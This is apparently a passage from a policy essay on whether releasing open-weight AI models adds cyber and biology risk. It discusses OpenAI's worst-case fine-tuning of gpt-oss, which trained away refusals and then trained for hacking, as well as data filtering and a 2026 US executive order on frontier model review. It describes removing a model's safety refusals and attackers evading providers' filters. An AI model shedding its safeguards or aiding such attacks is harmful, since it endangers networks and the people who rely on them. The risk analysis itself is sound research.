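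They first rewarded the model for answering harmful requests, which cut its refusals almost to zero with no loss of general ability. For biology, they then trained it to browse the web and answer specialist questions. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

The biology training worked to some extent, and the altered model scored above other open models on some tests and about level with them on others. It did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below the High level, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. The hacking training achieved very little, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 could take over any of the simulated networks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the altered model had not reached High in either field.

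This is the best attempt so far to measure marginal risk before a release. It may overstate the risk that gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models in the same way. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that a better attacker might have got more out of the model. They also had only the methods of 2025, while people who downloaded gpt-oss can retrain it with whatever methods and data appear later.

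Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. OpenAI roughly halved certain biology data in gpt-oss's training, but the model's biology scores were still about what one would expect from o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction. Casper and colleagues report better results when developers remove a whole field of science. The effects then seem to last, but much less so when developers target a narrow topic or a habit such as refusing harmful requests. They considered it an open question whether filtering could work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

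Moonshot provided some evidence on this question with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026 and released as open weights in November. The Next Web reported that the company had removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. The filtering therefore removed less than a fifth of the improvement, and the published model still scored more than twice as high as its predecessor.

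OpenAI's failed hacking training may help explain why. Wallace and colleagues found that the model mostly failed by managing its time badly, mishandling its tools or giving up on promising ideas too soon, mistakes that had little to do with security. If weak general skills limit a model, it will get better at hacking as it improves at other tasks, even if its developer removes all hacking material from its training.

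### The June 2026 order and the exemption

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that shifted government testing of AI models toward hacking. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to work with other agencies on a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the White House and CISA.

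The other was a voluntary arrangement with developers. A company can ask whether its model qualifies and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it. The government and the company choose those partners together to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to make developers get a license before publishing a model.

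WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's note to clients, points out that the government has no veto and that companies still decide when to release their models. Another firm, Wilson Sonsini, noted that Trump gave the decision to an intelligence agency instead of the Commerce Department, so developers might learn little about how officials judged their models. It also reported that earlier drafts allowed 90 days for review. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Trump dropped a draft in May after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and others argued that a 90-day review would help Chinese competitors.

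The exemption for open models came in the detailed framework, not in the text of Trump's order. Officials showed the framework to companies on August 4 but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it defined a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either term. The framework also stated that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release.

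Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described the exemption as covering models made by American companies, while The Philadelphia Inquirer said it included many Chinese ones. The difference may matter little, because a Chinese company is unlikely to volunteer its model to the NSA. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering adding open models later.

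It is unclear why officials left them out. Nvidia had staff at the meetings, and its chief executive had met Trump the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). This shows that Nvidia had access to officials, but it doesn't show that the company influenced their decision. Officials could also have defended the exemption on the merits, since NTIA had planned in 2024 to test the strongest closed models first, and an American open model weaker than Kimi K3 would add little to what hackers can already download.

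A senior executive at a company that officials had briefed told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the exemption made no sense, because open models can be just as dangerous. The executive has a point, particularly since nobody can recall published weights, so testing an open model can prevent harm only before release. If no American open model comes close to the threshold, including them would burden their developers very little, and if one does, the government should want to see it before release.

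Other critics objected to the secrecy. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but told Mitchell there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a formal request for a copy of the framework. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that officials had left most open developers out of the preview and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the document published. The White House still had not released it around September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

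The secrecy makes marginal risk harder to apply. An American developer who wants to know whether an open release would add to the danger can't compare the model with a threshold that only the NSA and its chosen companies know.

### When models can attack networks

Kapoor and colleagues rated the added risk from automated flaw-finding as low in 2024 because they knew of no attacker who had managed it with an open model, and free tools such as Metasploit already did some of the work. Defenders could also run the same software on their own systems and fix what it found. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that stronger models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defense.

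By the summer of 2026 the last of these was in doubt. The two OpenAI models behind the July break-in at Hugging Face carried out 17,600 hacking actions in five days, by Hugging Face's count. Those models were closed, so OpenAI could switch them off. Kimi K3, which anyone could download by the end of July, took over a whole simulated network in one attempt out of ten. Metasploit supplies ready-made attacks, but a person has to choose them and string them together.

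How much risk open weights add beyond closed models depends on the attacker. Closed models are more capable at hacking, but their makers can refuse requests and close accounts. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that companies often cannot tell whether someone looking for flaws is a criminal or a security specialist. The companies' filters therefore miss some attackers and block some defenders, as Hugging Face discovered when it investigated the July break-in. A skilled spy agency can probably get past these filters, so open weights make the most difference to attackers who can't, such as ordinary criminals and small hostile groups.

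The added risk of a release also depends on which open models are already out. Another model as good as Kimi K3 would have added very little risk in the autumn of 2026. Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro added a great deal, if the rise in test scores from 33% to 81% carries over to real attacks. Advocates of openness who rely on marginal risk have to accept that it counts against a release like K3.1 Pro.

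The capability gap gives defenders some protection. If open models match closed ones in hacking after four to seven months, the 30 days of early access would give the government roughly five to eight months to find and fix flaws before everyone has a tool as good. A large software company can do a lot in that time, but a small hospital may not even install the fixes. Trump's order directs CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. In the invented example, an open model causes 28 more break-ins or three fewer, depending on how well defenders protect themselves.

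The marginal risk argument therefore still supports letting American companies publish models up to about the level of the best ones available to download. It doesn't support a general rule that publication is safe, and the comparison with older tools will matter less as open models get better at hacking. Figures are missing on how many attacks criminals carry out with open models, how many succeed, and how quickly small organizations repair their systems. The order sets up a clearinghouse, run by the Treasury with the NSA and CISA, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The clearinghouse is well placed to collect some of these figures, but Trump did not ask it to.
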